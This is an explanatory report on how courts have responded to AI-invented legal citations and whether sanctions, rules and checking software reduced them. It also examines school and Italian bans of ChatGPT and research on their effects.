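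In July 2025 Judge Anna Manasco in Alabama similarly concluded that fines and embarrassment were not deterring lawyers, reasoning that otherwise there would not be so many earlier cases for her to cite. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a prisoner's lawsuit, the lawyers defending the state's former prison commissioner had filed motions with unchecked citations from ChatGPT. Manasco removed three lawyers from the case, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the state bar. She also required them to show her order to their other clients and to the judges in their other cases. She did not sanction the firm, which had tried to prevent such errors.

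Manasco's penalty targets a lawyer's reputation and future work, which probably matter more to a partner at a large firm than $5,000 does. It also burdens the client, whose new legal team has to learn the case.

The Fifth Circuit encountered the problem in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026). A trial judge had sanctioned a lawyer for suing without properly investigating his client's claim, and Heather Hersh of the same firm handled the appeal. The opinion lists 16 invented quotations and 5 other serious misstatements in Hersh's reply brief. The brief attributed several of the false quotations to the Supreme Court's leading decision on Rule 11 or to other well-known rulings, and it described one decision as reversing sanctions when it had upheld them. The cases were real this time, so checking that each one existed would not have revealed these errors.

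Hersh first told the court that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases and did not mention AI. When the judges asked her directly about AI, she said it had only helped her organise her arguments. They searched the free databases she had named, did not find the quotations and did not believe her. In February 2026 they fined her $2,500. Legal Newsline reports that she might have avoided the sanction by being candid.

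Chief Judge Elrod also looked back at the certificate rule her court had dropped in 2024, when the judges concluded that existing rules would deter such conduct. In 2026 she wrote that the problem was "getting worse—not better" and pointed to a public list of 239 American cases involving lawyers. She added that ignorance of the risk was no longer an excuse, if it had ever been one. Her account doesn't prove that the 2024 decision was wrong, since nobody knows what the certificate would have prevented.

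The largest penalties have grown a good deal since *Mata*. In 2026 the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Tennessee, Kentucky, Ohio and Michigan, fined two lawyers $15,000 each and made them pay their opponents' legal fees. The lawyers had refused to answer the court's questions about how they prepared their briefs. In a federal case in Oregon over a family vineyard, sanctions and costs came to about $110,000, and the judge threw out the claims that the invented cases were meant to support. Law360's *9th Circ. Suspends 2 Attys For 6 Months Over AI Hallucinations* reports that the Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers for six months after they admitted they had not vetted citations from unlicensed brief writers.

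But many penalties are small. Hersh paid half of the $5,000 that the *Mata* lawyers owed. Even in a murder appeal, New Mexico's highest court fined a defence lawyer only $5,000 over an AI-tainted brief, according to Law360's *New Mexico Atty Hit With $5K Fine For Bot-Tainted Brief*.

Judges have reacted more severely to lawyers lying about invented cases than to lawyers filing them. This gives lawyers a good reason to confess quickly, which saves everyone time. But lawyers who expect a light penalty if they confess promptly have less reason to check a brief before filing it.

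### When the error was the judge's

Judges' chambers have made the same mistake. In July 2025 two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, withdrew rulings that contained false quotations or other serious errors. They later told a US senator that a law clerk in one case and an intern in the other had used AI, and that the drafts had gone out before the usual review. Both judges tightened their internal procedures, and neither paid a fine. The federal courts' administrative office also circulated interim guidance on AI.

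Court orders containing AI errors still affected the parties. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports on the appeal over a Mississippi law against diversity programmes, in which a Fifth Circuit judge asked why a panel should keep an order that contained AI hallucinations. The judge also asked whether anyone could be confident that the made-up citations had not influenced the decision. An opponent or judge has a chance to catch a lawyer's false citation before it affects a ruling, unlike an error in the court's own order.

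### The Tenth Circuit's rule

National rules have made little progress. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that federal officials are close to shelving their project over worries about burdening lawyers and how to define AI. Grossman and colleagues raised largely the same objections in 2023. Some individual courts have adopted their own rules. Connecticut's state judges now require filers to verify AI-generated citations and evidence independently, and those who don't could lose their cases, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.

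Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* reports that the Tenth Circuit, in Denver, sanctioned a lawyer over a brief with seven citations that ChatGPT had invented. The case gave the court its own reason to act. The court's *FRAP and Local Rules* page shows that it opened draft rules for comment on 18 September 2026 and published the final version on 20 November. The rules take effect on 1 January 2027 and make the Tenth Circuit the first federal appeals court with a rule specifically on AI.

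The rule allows lawyers and self-represented litigants to use AI if they certify that a person has checked the filing. According to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI, in *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), that person must confirm that every authority exists, that the quotations and citations are accurate, and that the decisions support the arguments. The last check matters most after *Fletcher* because it covers real cases misused in a brief.

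The Fifth Circuit had thought the existing duty to check was enough. The Tenth Circuit's clerk, Chris Wolpert, agreed that the duty already existed but told Reuters that the court kept seeing AI-assisted filings that did not meet it, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA in *У США юристів можуть зобов'язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026). RAPSI reports that Wolpert also said the draft drew only a few comments. Perhaps lawyers had grown used to such certificates by then, or had tired of the argument.

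Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, explains that the court may penalize violations by striking the document, treating the affected issue as waived, or dismissing the appeal. It may also order payment of some of the opponent's legal fees. The sanction can fall on the lawyer, the client or both, so a client who never saw the brief could lose an appeal because nobody checked it.

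## Have court rules and sanctions reduced invented citations?

Courts seemed to be reporting fewer invented citations by November 2026, when the Tenth Circuit published its rule, than at the start of the year. Nearly all the evidence comes from a database that one researcher, Damien Charlotin, keeps alongside his job teaching legal data analysis.

### Counting the cases

Charlotin began his database in April 2025, when he noticed how little data there was on language models' mistakes in court. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). His coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get. The database had 129 cases around the end of May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. It had 912 in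 late January 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November.

Charlotin's database includes a case only if a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on false material from AI. A passing remark isn't enough, and an opponent's accusation usually isn't either. The database therefore omits cases where a lawyer withdraws a bad brief after a phone call from the other side, or a judge ignores a false citation without comment.

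For 2026, Robert gives 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November. The last figure covers 54 of the quarter's 92 days. At the same pace, the full quarter would reach about 200, roughly half the third quarter's figure. But Charlotin is least likely to have found the newest decisions yet.

Charlotin's own totals show that some decisions reach him late. Subtracting the decisions from the four quarters of 2026 from his total of 2,334 leaves 944 from earlier years. In late January 2026, his database held 912 cases, at least 50 of them from that month, so at most 862 were from earlier years. He must have added at least 82 earlier decisions since then. If most of those came from the last months of 2025, as seems likely, a count made a few weeks after a quarter ends can fall well short.

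The third-quarter figure of 376 was counted less than eight weeks after the quarter ended, and it will probably rise too. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites an October version of the database with 1,264 decisions from 2026. By 23 November the database had 1,273 from the first three quarters alone, so Charlotin had added at least nine decisions from those quarters since the October version. Some of the 19 per cent drop between the first quarter and the third may therefore disappear.

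The dates are also those of the decisions, which come months after the filings they discuss. Mata's lawyers filed their invented cases in March 2023, and Castel fined them in June. In *Fletcher*, Elrod mentions that the court first asked about the brief about three months after it was filed, and the sanction took another two. With such delays, a decision from the summer of 2026 probably concerns a brief from that spring or the winter before. Any change lawyers made in the autumn will barely show in decisions before 2027.

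And the fall is only a fall within 2026. The year's 1,390 decisions already outnumber those of all earlier years together.

A similar British list, kept by the barrister Matthew Lee, grew from 76 entries in early September 2026 to 100 in late October. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) recalls that he knew of only two or three British cases in February 2025 and expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now. His list is still consistent with Charlotin's quarterly figures, because a running total can only go up, thirteen of his entries arrived in a single batch, and he includes suspected and disputed cases as well as confirmed ones.

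### Who gets caught

Most entries in both collections come from people without a lawyer. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded Charlotin's database on 12 October and counted 885 self-represented litigants (59 per cent) and 587 lawyers among 1,492 US entries. Lee provisionally attributes 64 per cent of his British entries to people without a lawyer and 18 per cent to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear.

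Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* gives the best profile of the lawyers, covering 114 US cases from June 2023 to early October 2025. Some of these lawyers received sanctions, while others had only come under suspicion. Half of the 129 firms and offices involved were solo practices, and another 39.5 per cent had between 2 and 25 lawyers. The lawyers represented plaintiffs in 56 per cent of the cases and defendants in 31 per cent. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases. ChatGPT appeared in 18 and Westlaw's AI tools, the next most common, in six.

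These shares don't measure how risk differs by firm size. Pfefferkorn describes the US legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so a random sample of lawyers would also include many from such practices. Big firms also have more people who might catch a false citation before it reaches a judge.

Products sold to lawyers have caused problems as well as ChatGPT. In Vaquill's later count, they appeared in roughly 30 to 40 of the 117 entries for US lawyers that named a tool. The near-ban in western North Carolina exempts services such as Westlaw, so it doesn't cover some of the tools that have got lawyers into trouble.

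Five of the lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample appeared in more than one case. Courts called out one family lawyer four times in thirty days, probably too quickly for the first rebuke to have had much effect.

### Why the count fell

If sanctions were the main cause of the decline, cases involving lawyers should have fallen faster than those involving people who represent themselves, because lawyers have a licence and a reputation to lose. Pfefferkorn's October 2025 download contained 114 US cases involving lawyers and 160 involving self-represented litigants, so lawyers made up 42 per cent of the two groups. They made up about 39 per cent of the cases Charlotin added over the next year, according to Vaquill's count.

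That shift is very small and could easily have another cause, such as more people without lawyers starting to use chatbots. The comparison is also crude, because the year in question includes both the rise and the fall. A better one would split Charlotin's quarterly figures, which anyone can download, by type of party.

The punishments that make headlines are also unusual. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 and a sum of money in 158, with a median of $3,000. At least 313 entries, more than half, record neither. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) argue in *Who Checks the Citations?* that sanctions are reactive and unevenly applied, and that they do nothing about the reasons people file unchecked citations.

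Greater awareness that chatbots make up cases may be the explanation, although earlier warnings were not enough. Willison expected the publicity around *Mata* in 2023 to teach many lawyers to avoid the mistake, but in 2025 he called that assumption naive. In *Fletcher*, Elrod listed news stories, training courses, scholarly articles and judges' appeals, all of which came before a further increase in invented citations.

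Awareness spreads slowly partly because there are always new users. A person who sues a landlord once has no reason to follow legal news, and courts have done little to reach such people. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out in a companion article, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, that courts' instructions for self-represented litigants do not mention AI or invented citations, and they cite a New Jersey guide from December 2024 as an example.

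Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. Demir disagrees, at least about the models, and cites Liu and colleagues' finding that error rates did not fall steadily from one version of ChatGPT to the next. Liu's team gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight models, each of which had been the default for ChatGPT's free users. They looked up more than 8,000 citations in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database of US court decisions. They counted a citation as false if no such case existed or if it led to a case with a different name.

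Early models, based on GPT-3.5, got about 25 per cent of citations wrong. The best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, got 1.23 per cent wrong, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025, was back up to 6.57 per cent. That difference matters more than it may seem, because one false citation is enough to spoil a brief. If each citation has a chance *p* of being false, and errors are independent, the chance that a brief with *n* citations contains at least one is

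1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a brief with ten citations, this comes to about 12 per cent at GPT-4o's rate and 49 per cent at GPT-5.1's. Newer models also put more citations into each document and cite less famous cases, which take longer to check.

The experiment only partly tests Charlotin's explanation, because it covers only free ChatGPT and ends in late 2025. People probably drafted many of the filings behind the decisions of early 2026 with models from around that time, and the experiment gives little reason to think those models made fewer errors. Decisions from the summer and autumn mostly concern later filings, some drafted with later models, and Charlotin may well be right about those.

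But better models don't guarantee fewer cases. The biggest improvement in the series had already happened by mid-2024, yet Vaquill's count of US cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025. This was presumably because many more people were using AI and many more judges were looking out for its mistakes.

AI use has continued to grow. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey from the summer of 2026 in which 96 per cent of law firms' summer associates, who are mostly students, said they used AI at work, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection cases, filed in two California counties in 2026, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*. If the number of errors fell while use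 rose, the chance of an uncaught error in each AI-assisted filing must have fallen by more than 19 per cent.

That conclusion depends on courts and Charlotin noticing errors as reliably as before, which there is some reason to doubt. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial databases, attach a notice to decisions that discuss invented cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a librarian who had set up automatic alerts for Westlaw's notice and learned that its wording had changed only because the alerts stopped. Lexis was also changing its notice. It is unclear whether this affected Charlotin's searches, but anyone who relied on the old wording would have seen the number of cases drop suddenly for reasons unrelated to lawyers' behaviour.

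Judges may also be losing interest in invented cases. After writing several indignant pages about the first one in a courtroom, a judge may give the tenth only a line in a footnote. That is too little for inclusion in Charlotin's database, which would lower the count. But more opposing lawyers now check citations, which should raise it.

Better models and tools seem the most likely main cause of the drop in recorded cases, though less complete logging is also a serious possibility. Either would reduce recorded cases among both lawyers and self-represented litigants, which is roughly consistent with each group's share of the total. Without sanctions, there might have been even more errors, but we can't tell from the counts.

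Charlotin and Elrod use the same data but disagree about how serious the problem is. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered, while Elrod wrote in February that the problem was greater than ever and showed no sign of letting up. A couple of thousand decisions is tiny next to the number of documents that courts receive, but it is a minimum, and in each case an opponent or a judge spends hours searching for something that doesn't exist.

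### Real cases, false claims

The decline in invented cases would be less welcome if other errors were replacing them. Robert's source for the trend, a Law.com report of 16 November 2026, had a headline suggesting that subtler errors may be doing so. Elrod had already written in February that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes or statements of law" attached to real cases, and Calvert (2026) repeated the remark in July in *A Ceaseless Struggle*.

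Elrod's view that misrepresented real authorities are replacing invented cases is an experienced judge's impression. *Fletcher* is a good example, but Elrod gave no figures. Demir reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters (42 per cent) in Charlotin's database in October involved a real authority that did not support the claim. The error is therefore common, but showing that it is replacing invented cases would require knowing how the number has changed.

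Charlotin's database entries from January 2026 suggest that courts rarely deal with subtle errors in filings that contain no fabrications. Of the 50 most recent decisions in the database late that month, 47 involved at least one outright fabrication, and only three were about false quotations or misdescribed cases alone. Either filings with only subtle errors were still unusual, or judges seldom discovered them unless an invented case had first made them suspicious. If judges do need that prompt, fewer invented cases would mean fewer discoveries of subtle errors as well, and the database would show a decline in both even if subtle errors were as common as before.

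Subtle errors, such as citing a real case for the wrong point, are easier to miss. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* explains that such a case passes a search in KeyCite, Westlaw's citation-checking service. A quick skim may even confirm that the case is about a related area of law. To find the mistake, someone has to read the decision and compare it with the claim in the brief.

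Some lawyers have replaced an obvious error with a subtle one while supposedly correcting it. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist and only deleted the quotation marks, so the filing still misdescribed the decisions. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, the firm had written rules on AI, and over 200 of his colleagues had received training. The judge fined him $2,500 and did not punish the firm. According to Vaquill, the lawyers in the Oregon vineyard case deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that the cases had supposedly established, and the judge called this a coverup.

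These are real instances of displacement, but the evidence for it across the courts as a whole is much weaker. Misdescribed cases can become a larger share of all errors because invented ones are disappearing, even if the number of misdescribed cases stays the same. Lawyers also misdescribed cases long before AI, so judges may be noticing some of these errors now only because they check citations more closely.

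### Software that checks citations

A program can check whether a case exists far more cheaply than a law clerk can. Hicks explains that Free Law Project, the nonprofit behind CourtListener, offers free tools for comparing AI's legal work with real court records. Charlotin has developed his own checker, PelAIkan. In one Kansas case, the court had not established whether a self-represented plaintiff's brief contained invented material. PelAIkan found at least two instances and several misdescribed authorities.

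Liu and colleagues built a benchmark, LePhantomCite, to measure how well language models do this work. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs from 2012 to 2021, too early to contain AI text, and planted errors in half of them. They also added 300 descriptions of court rulings that language models had written for an earlier study, checked them by hand, and found only 42 correct.

The checking software first picks out every citation, along with any quotation and the legal claim attached to it. It keeps a list that marks each item as correct, false or pending. At each step the model chooses an action, such as searching a case-law database, opening a decision or searching the web, and updates the list. It may take up to 30 steps per excerpt. The table shows how many of the planted errors OpenAI's GPT-5 found with this software.

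| Error | What a checker needs | Share found by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A database lookup | Over 80% |
| The citation leads to a different case | A database lookup | Over 80% |
| The quotation differs from the original | The text of the decision | 95% |
| The case does not support the claim | The text, and an understanding of it | 83% |
| The page number is wrong | A copy with official page numbers | 53% |

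Overall, GPT-5 found 84 per cent of the errors when it could look things up, compared with 58 per cent when it couldn't. But only 41 per cent of the passages it flagged contained an error. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Opus 4.8, found only 63 per cent of the errors, but 76 per cent of the passages it flagged contained one.

A court that used such software would see a higher proportion of false alarms than this, because errors are much rarer in real briefs than in a test set where half the excerpts contain one. A person would therefore have to confirm every flag before a judge accused anybody. The software also unexpectedly found more than ten citation typos that the people who wrote the old briefs had missed.

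Thoroughness also takes time. GPT-5 averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt, even though half of the excerpts had no more than two citations. The longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations, which would take thousands of steps at that pace. GPT-5 reached its limit of 30 steps in almost 30 per cent of the test excerpts.

The models can be very cheap. Demir tested whether they could match a passage from a court opinion to the correct ruling of the case it cited. The most expensive of the ten models cost 66 cents per thousand questions, and another was equally accurate for one fifty-fifth of the price. But when Demir replaced the correct answer with "none of these", the six ordinary language models chose a wrong ruling between 38 and 86 per cent of the time. The most cautious model, a type that gives a probability for each option rather than writing text, did so 30 per cent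 of the time, but it also rejected the right ruling 26 per cent of the time when it was available. Demir halved the number of wrong citations by accepting an answer only when two models of different types agreed and sending the rest to a person.

Cheap access to court decisions is harder to provide. Liu and colleagues note that the federal courts' system charges by the page and that commercial services can charge up to $100 for a query. Free databases are incomplete, and a weak model mistakes a missing case for an invented one. The test set included 132 genuine citations for which CourtListener, a free database, returned no match. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66 per cent of them as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25 per cent.

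In Canada, the free database CanLII covers courts throughout the country, and one tribunal has said that a simple search there is enough to check whether a case exists. An American judge cannot reasonably expect the same check from someone without a Westlaw subscription. Liu and colleagues fear that heavier sanctions, without better access to case law, would drive people who cannot afford a lawyer away from AI altogether, while law firms kept using it.

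They also suggest that courts could run a checker when a document arrives, or before it is filed. This seems more promising than another certificate, at least for invented cases, because it does not depend on the filer knowing or caring about the risk. A self-represented litigant who is told immediately that a case cannot be found still has time to remove it.

### How to test a standing order

Pfefferkorn observes that invented citations have persisted despite standing orders, but there might have been even more without the orders. Charlotin, Lee, and Liu and colleagues don't compare courts with and without such orders either. This evidence therefore doesn't show whether the orders work.

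Because courts adopted their rules at different times, a researcher could run a difference-in-differences study with several starting dates, using courts that had not yet adopted a rule as the comparison. In its simplest form, the model is

*Y*(c,t) = court(c) + quarter(t) + β × rule(c,t) + error

Here *Y* is the share of filings in court *c* and quarter *t* that contain at least one invented citation. The court term accounts for lasting differences between courts, and the quarter term accounts for changes that affect all courts at once, such as a new model or a widely reported fine. The rule term is 1 once a court's rule is in force and 0 before, so β is the rule's effect. Because that effect may grow or fade with time, courts that adopted a rule early would make poor comparisons for those that adopted one late. The researcher should use only courts still without a rule as the comparison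 group.

To measure *Y*, the researcher would draw random samples of filings by filing date, run every citation through a checker, and have a person confirm the false ones, whether or not the court noticed them. Recorded cases would be an unreliable measure because a new rule makes judges check citations more closely. Oliver Roberts has proposed that US courts report all AI-related sanctions to their central administrative office, according to Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026). That would improve the data on sanctions but still miss every error the courts didn't catch.

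The samples would have to be large. Suppose 1 per cent of filings contain an invented citation and a rule halves that. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the study would need about 11,000 filings in each of four groups: courts with and without the rule, before and after it took effect. It would need more if errors cluster among a few lawyers. Nobody could check so many documents by hand, but a database lookup can screen for cases that don't exist.

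Courts don't adopt rules at random, so the study should leave the months just before adoption out of the baseline to guard against regression to the mean. A lawyer who starts checking citations because of Starr's order is also likely to check them for other judges, which would make the order look less effective than it is.

Researchers could reduce the first problem by comparing judges within a single courthouse. Many US federal courts assign cases to judges largely at random, so where only some judges have a standing order, which lawyers must comply with it is largely a matter of chance. Researchers could also study the Tenth Circuit's rule, because its start date of 1 January 2027 is known in advance and the Fifth Circuit, which rejected a similar rule, could serve as a comparison. A single appeals court may receive too few briefs for a firm answer, so it would be better to combine its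 data with data from other courts.

The same samples could show whether false quotations and misdescribed rulings increased as a rule reduced invented cases. A computer can find an invented case in seconds, but somebody has to read the cited case to catch the other errors.

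## What happened when schools and a whole country banned chatbots?

New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, within weeks of its release, because schools had requested the block, according to Government Technology's *New York City Department of Education Bans ChatGPT*. The block became public in early January 2023. Unlike the judges who reacted to *Mata*, the department named no incident in which ChatGPT had done harm. It was responding to a product launch and to alarming press coverage, such as an *Atlantic* essay in which an English teacher argued that the chatbot meant the "end of high school English".

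### New York's first ban

A spokesperson for New York City's education department said it was worried about students' learning and about the safety and accuracy of ChatGPT's answers. But the department blocked ChatGPT only on its own devices and networks. Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks* pointed out that students could still open the site elsewhere, so the block did not stop them from using it to write essays at home. Schools that wanted to study the technology could also request access. David Banks, the schools chancellor, later explained in *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard* that the department had simply added ChatGPT to a list of restricted websites that included YouTube, Netflix and Roblox.

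Calling this a ban was an exaggeration, but by Banks's count it had prompted more than 1,000 news articles by May. In February, officials were already reconsidering and looking for the right "guardrails" for classroom use, according to City & State's *After banning ChatGPT, NYC Schools consider how to use it* (2023).

In May Banks announced that the city would encourage schools to explore AI. He wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what AI could do for students and teachers, and that students would need to understand it at work. Some teachers were already using it. At a middle school in Queens, students asked ChatGPT questions and then checked whether its answers were accurate. Banks still thought the initial caution had been justified. His essay contains no figures on cheating, learning or AI use, so the reversal was no better supported by evidence than the ban.

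Education Week (2023) reports that Los Angeles and other large districts had also blocked the site. Many universities relied on AI-writing detectors instead. By September 2024, Banks was telling administrators that AI could "revolutionize" the school system, according to Chalkbeat's *AI's new role in NYC schools?* (2024).

### Did students cheat more?

Surveys of American high school students by researchers at Stanford found no jump in cheating at first. For years before ChatGPT, 60 to 70 per cent of students had admitted to some form of cheating in the previous month. In 2023 the share was about the same or slightly lower. But chatbots may partly replace other ways of cheating, such as copying from a friend, so students could have changed methods without changing the total.

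The 2023 surveys also came early. The Pew Research Center found that 13 per cent of American teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork that year, and 26 per cent a year later. If AI does increase cheating, the effect would have been hard to see while so few students used it.

None of these figures shows whether blocking ChatGPT reduced its use. Measuring that would require a difference-in-differences study of districts with and without a block, using an anonymous survey that also asked about phones and home computers. A school that checked only its own network logs would conclude that its ban had worked even if every student had switched to mobile data.

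Students who use chatbots without cheating may still learn less. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) cites one experiment in which learners who practised with a language model did significantly worse than a control group when they later had to work without it. In another experiment it cites, students who used a language model got better at coding but improved little at finding and correcting errors. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) also describes the research as mixed, with some studies finding that AI tutors help and others linking AI-assisted essay writing to weaker critical thinking. A complete ban would prevent helpful uses as well as harmful ones.

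### The bans of 2026

New York has since changed its mind again. In March 2026 the school system proposed guidelines that would have left most decisions about student use to individual teachers. After a backlash it put them on hold, and the new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted the draft had "missed the mark", according to Tech Policy Press' *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*.

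On 2 September the city announced a one-year moratorium on students' use of generative AI, from classes for two-year-olds up to eighth grade, when pupils are about 13. It covers nearly 600,000 children, two thirds of the system's students, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Students in every grade may not use companion chatbots, which offer emotional support. High schools may apply for five pilots, which together can include up to 50,000 students. The policy makes exceptions for students with disabilities and those learning English, among others.

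On the same day, board members in Los Angeles learned that their district had stopped all students from using generative AI on its devices. Until then, students aged 13 or over could use approved tools after lessons in digital citizenship, according to K-12 Dive. Blume (2026), in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*, reports that administrators had acted on their own authority, in the spirit of a June vote to limit screen time. This suggests that Los Angeles was not copying the other ban, although the two announcements came hours apart. In Chicago, school board candidates are signing a pledge to demand a three-year moratorium.

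There was again no single failure behind these decisions. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, attributes both to parents' worries about technology in schools. She also calls such a ban technically very difficult, because so many digital tools now include AI. In 2022 a district could block one website. New York now has to switch off the AI features in roughly 38 other educational products, and it will drop any product in which that is impossible, according to Klein (2026), in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*

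But Los Angeles still has no rule for students' own devices, so the old gap remains. Blume reports that the district can track AI use on a personal device if the student is logged into a school account, which gives students a reason to log out.

Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the education nonprofit Digital Promise, objects that children from better-off families will learn to use AI at home while poor children go without. Whether that hurts poor children depends partly on how the others use it. Using a chatbot as a maths tutor gives a child an advantage that having it write essays may not.

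New York plans to study the results. A coalition of students, parents, teachers and experts is due to report in April 2027, and New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* promises a "limited evaluation plan" for the pilots. The moratorium will be hard to judge because it began in all the affected grades at once, so the city has no similar group of pupils for comparison. The coalition's report will probably come too early to use that spring's state test results.

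The city could learn more from the pilots. Schools have to apply for them, and those that apply probably have more enthusiastic teachers, so simply comparing pilot schools with schools that didn't apply would be misleading. Officials currently plan to review applications case by case. If more schools apply than the city can accept, officials could instead choose among them by lottery and compare the schools selected with the applicants that weren't.

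### Italy shuts out ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed payment details of a small share of subscribers. OpenAI took the service offline and fixed the bug. On 31 March Italy's data protection authority announced that it was blocking ChatGPT. It cited the leak and objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting huge amounts of personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI cut off Italian users and restored their access on 28 April.

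Italy's ChatGPT ban is a much better case for researchers than the school bans. It was sudden, applied to a single country, and was imposed for reasons unrelated to Italians' productivity. Neighbouring countries with the same EU privacy law kept ChatGPT, so they make a good comparison group.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used difference-in-differences to compare 1,786 GitHub users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, records the time of every public action. The main measure was whether a user published a release, a finished version of a program for others to download.

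On the first Monday and Tuesday of the ban, the chance that an Italian programmer published a release fell by about half. Over the next three working days, it did not differ significantly from the chance for programmers in Austria and France.

That drop is less dramatic than it sounds. Releases are rare, so the fall was 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4 per cent a day. It appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation. For the same two days, the paper tested four measures of activity in each of two groups, and just one of the eight results was statistically significant. If the ban had done nothing and the eight tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result at the usual 5 per cent level would be

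1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34

So a false alarm would not have been surprising.

The evidence that Italians tried to get around the ban is stronger. A virtual private network, or VPN, can make an Italian user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky used data from other EU countries to estimate how often Italians would have searched for VPNs without the ban. On the first working day of the ban, search interest was 52 points above that estimate on Google's 100-point scale, and the gap faded over the next three days. They also examined Tor, a network that hides where its users are. The number of people using its ordinary connections barely changed, but use of its "bridges", which are harder for websites to detect and block, rose by roughly a tenth that week.

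These data cover everyone in Italy, and searching for a VPN is not the same as using one. Still, the simplest explanation is that many people regained access to ChatGPT within days. Bonabi and colleagues show that Italian searches for VPNs returned to normal once the ban ended, which is consistent with this explanation.

### Three estimates of the cost

A year later the same two economists, Kreitmeir and Raschky, replaced their first paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used data on more than 36,000 programmers and added Spain to the comparison group. This time they found no significant overall effect on output, but Italians became less likely to close an "issue", GitHub's term for a reported bug or other task.

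Less experienced programmers seemed to do better without ChatGPT. They were about 10 per cent more likely to contribute something on a given day, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. After a correction for the number of tests, the result on accepted changes held but the one on output weakened. The paper suggests that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing down beginners, who are less able to spot faulty code, but it also notes that ChatGPT may simply have distracted them.

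Bonabi and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They followed programmers in Italy, France and Portugal for sixteen weeks and counted how many projects, code changes and proposed changes each produced. Italian output fell by 6.4 per cent over the four weeks of the ban, and by 8.7 per cent in the first week. Novices' output fell the most, by 15.2 per cent, and more experienced users showed no significant change.

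| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 8,193 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period under the ban | Two working days, then three more | Four working days | Four weeks |
| Main measure | Any release that day | Any contribution that day | Number of contributions per week |
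| Overall effect | Releases down by half for two days, among users listing an organisation | None on output | Down 6.4% (8.7% in the first week) |
| Less experienced users | No clear pattern | More likely to contribute | Down 15.2% |

The papers disagree partly because they measure productivity differently. If a programmer makes eight code changes instead of ten, a count of changes shows a drop, but a yes-or-no measure of whether the programmer made any changes does not. This can't explain all of the disagreement, because Kreitmeir and Raschky say their results were similar when they used counts.

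The papers also define "less experienced" differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky include anyone who opened a GitHub account in 2017 or later, so some of these people had been on the site for six years. Bonabi and colleagues use the newest quarter of accounts. Perhaps real beginners depended on ChatGPT, while people with a few years' practice were better off without it. But account age is only a rough guide to skill, since a veteran programmer can open a new account.

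The longer study seems the better guide to the total effect on output, because four working days before Easter is a very short time to judge anyone's work. It also gives some support to the idea of a quick recovery, since the fall was clear only in the first week. Output was close to normal in the second and third weeks, then dipped again in the fourth.

The paper overstates the evidence that few programmers got around the ban, however. It checks this by looking at the first week alone, assuming that few people would have had a VPN by then, but searches for VPNs peaked that week. It also rules out a switch to rival chatbots because Google's and Anthropic's had not reached the EU, but Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, was still available in Italy.

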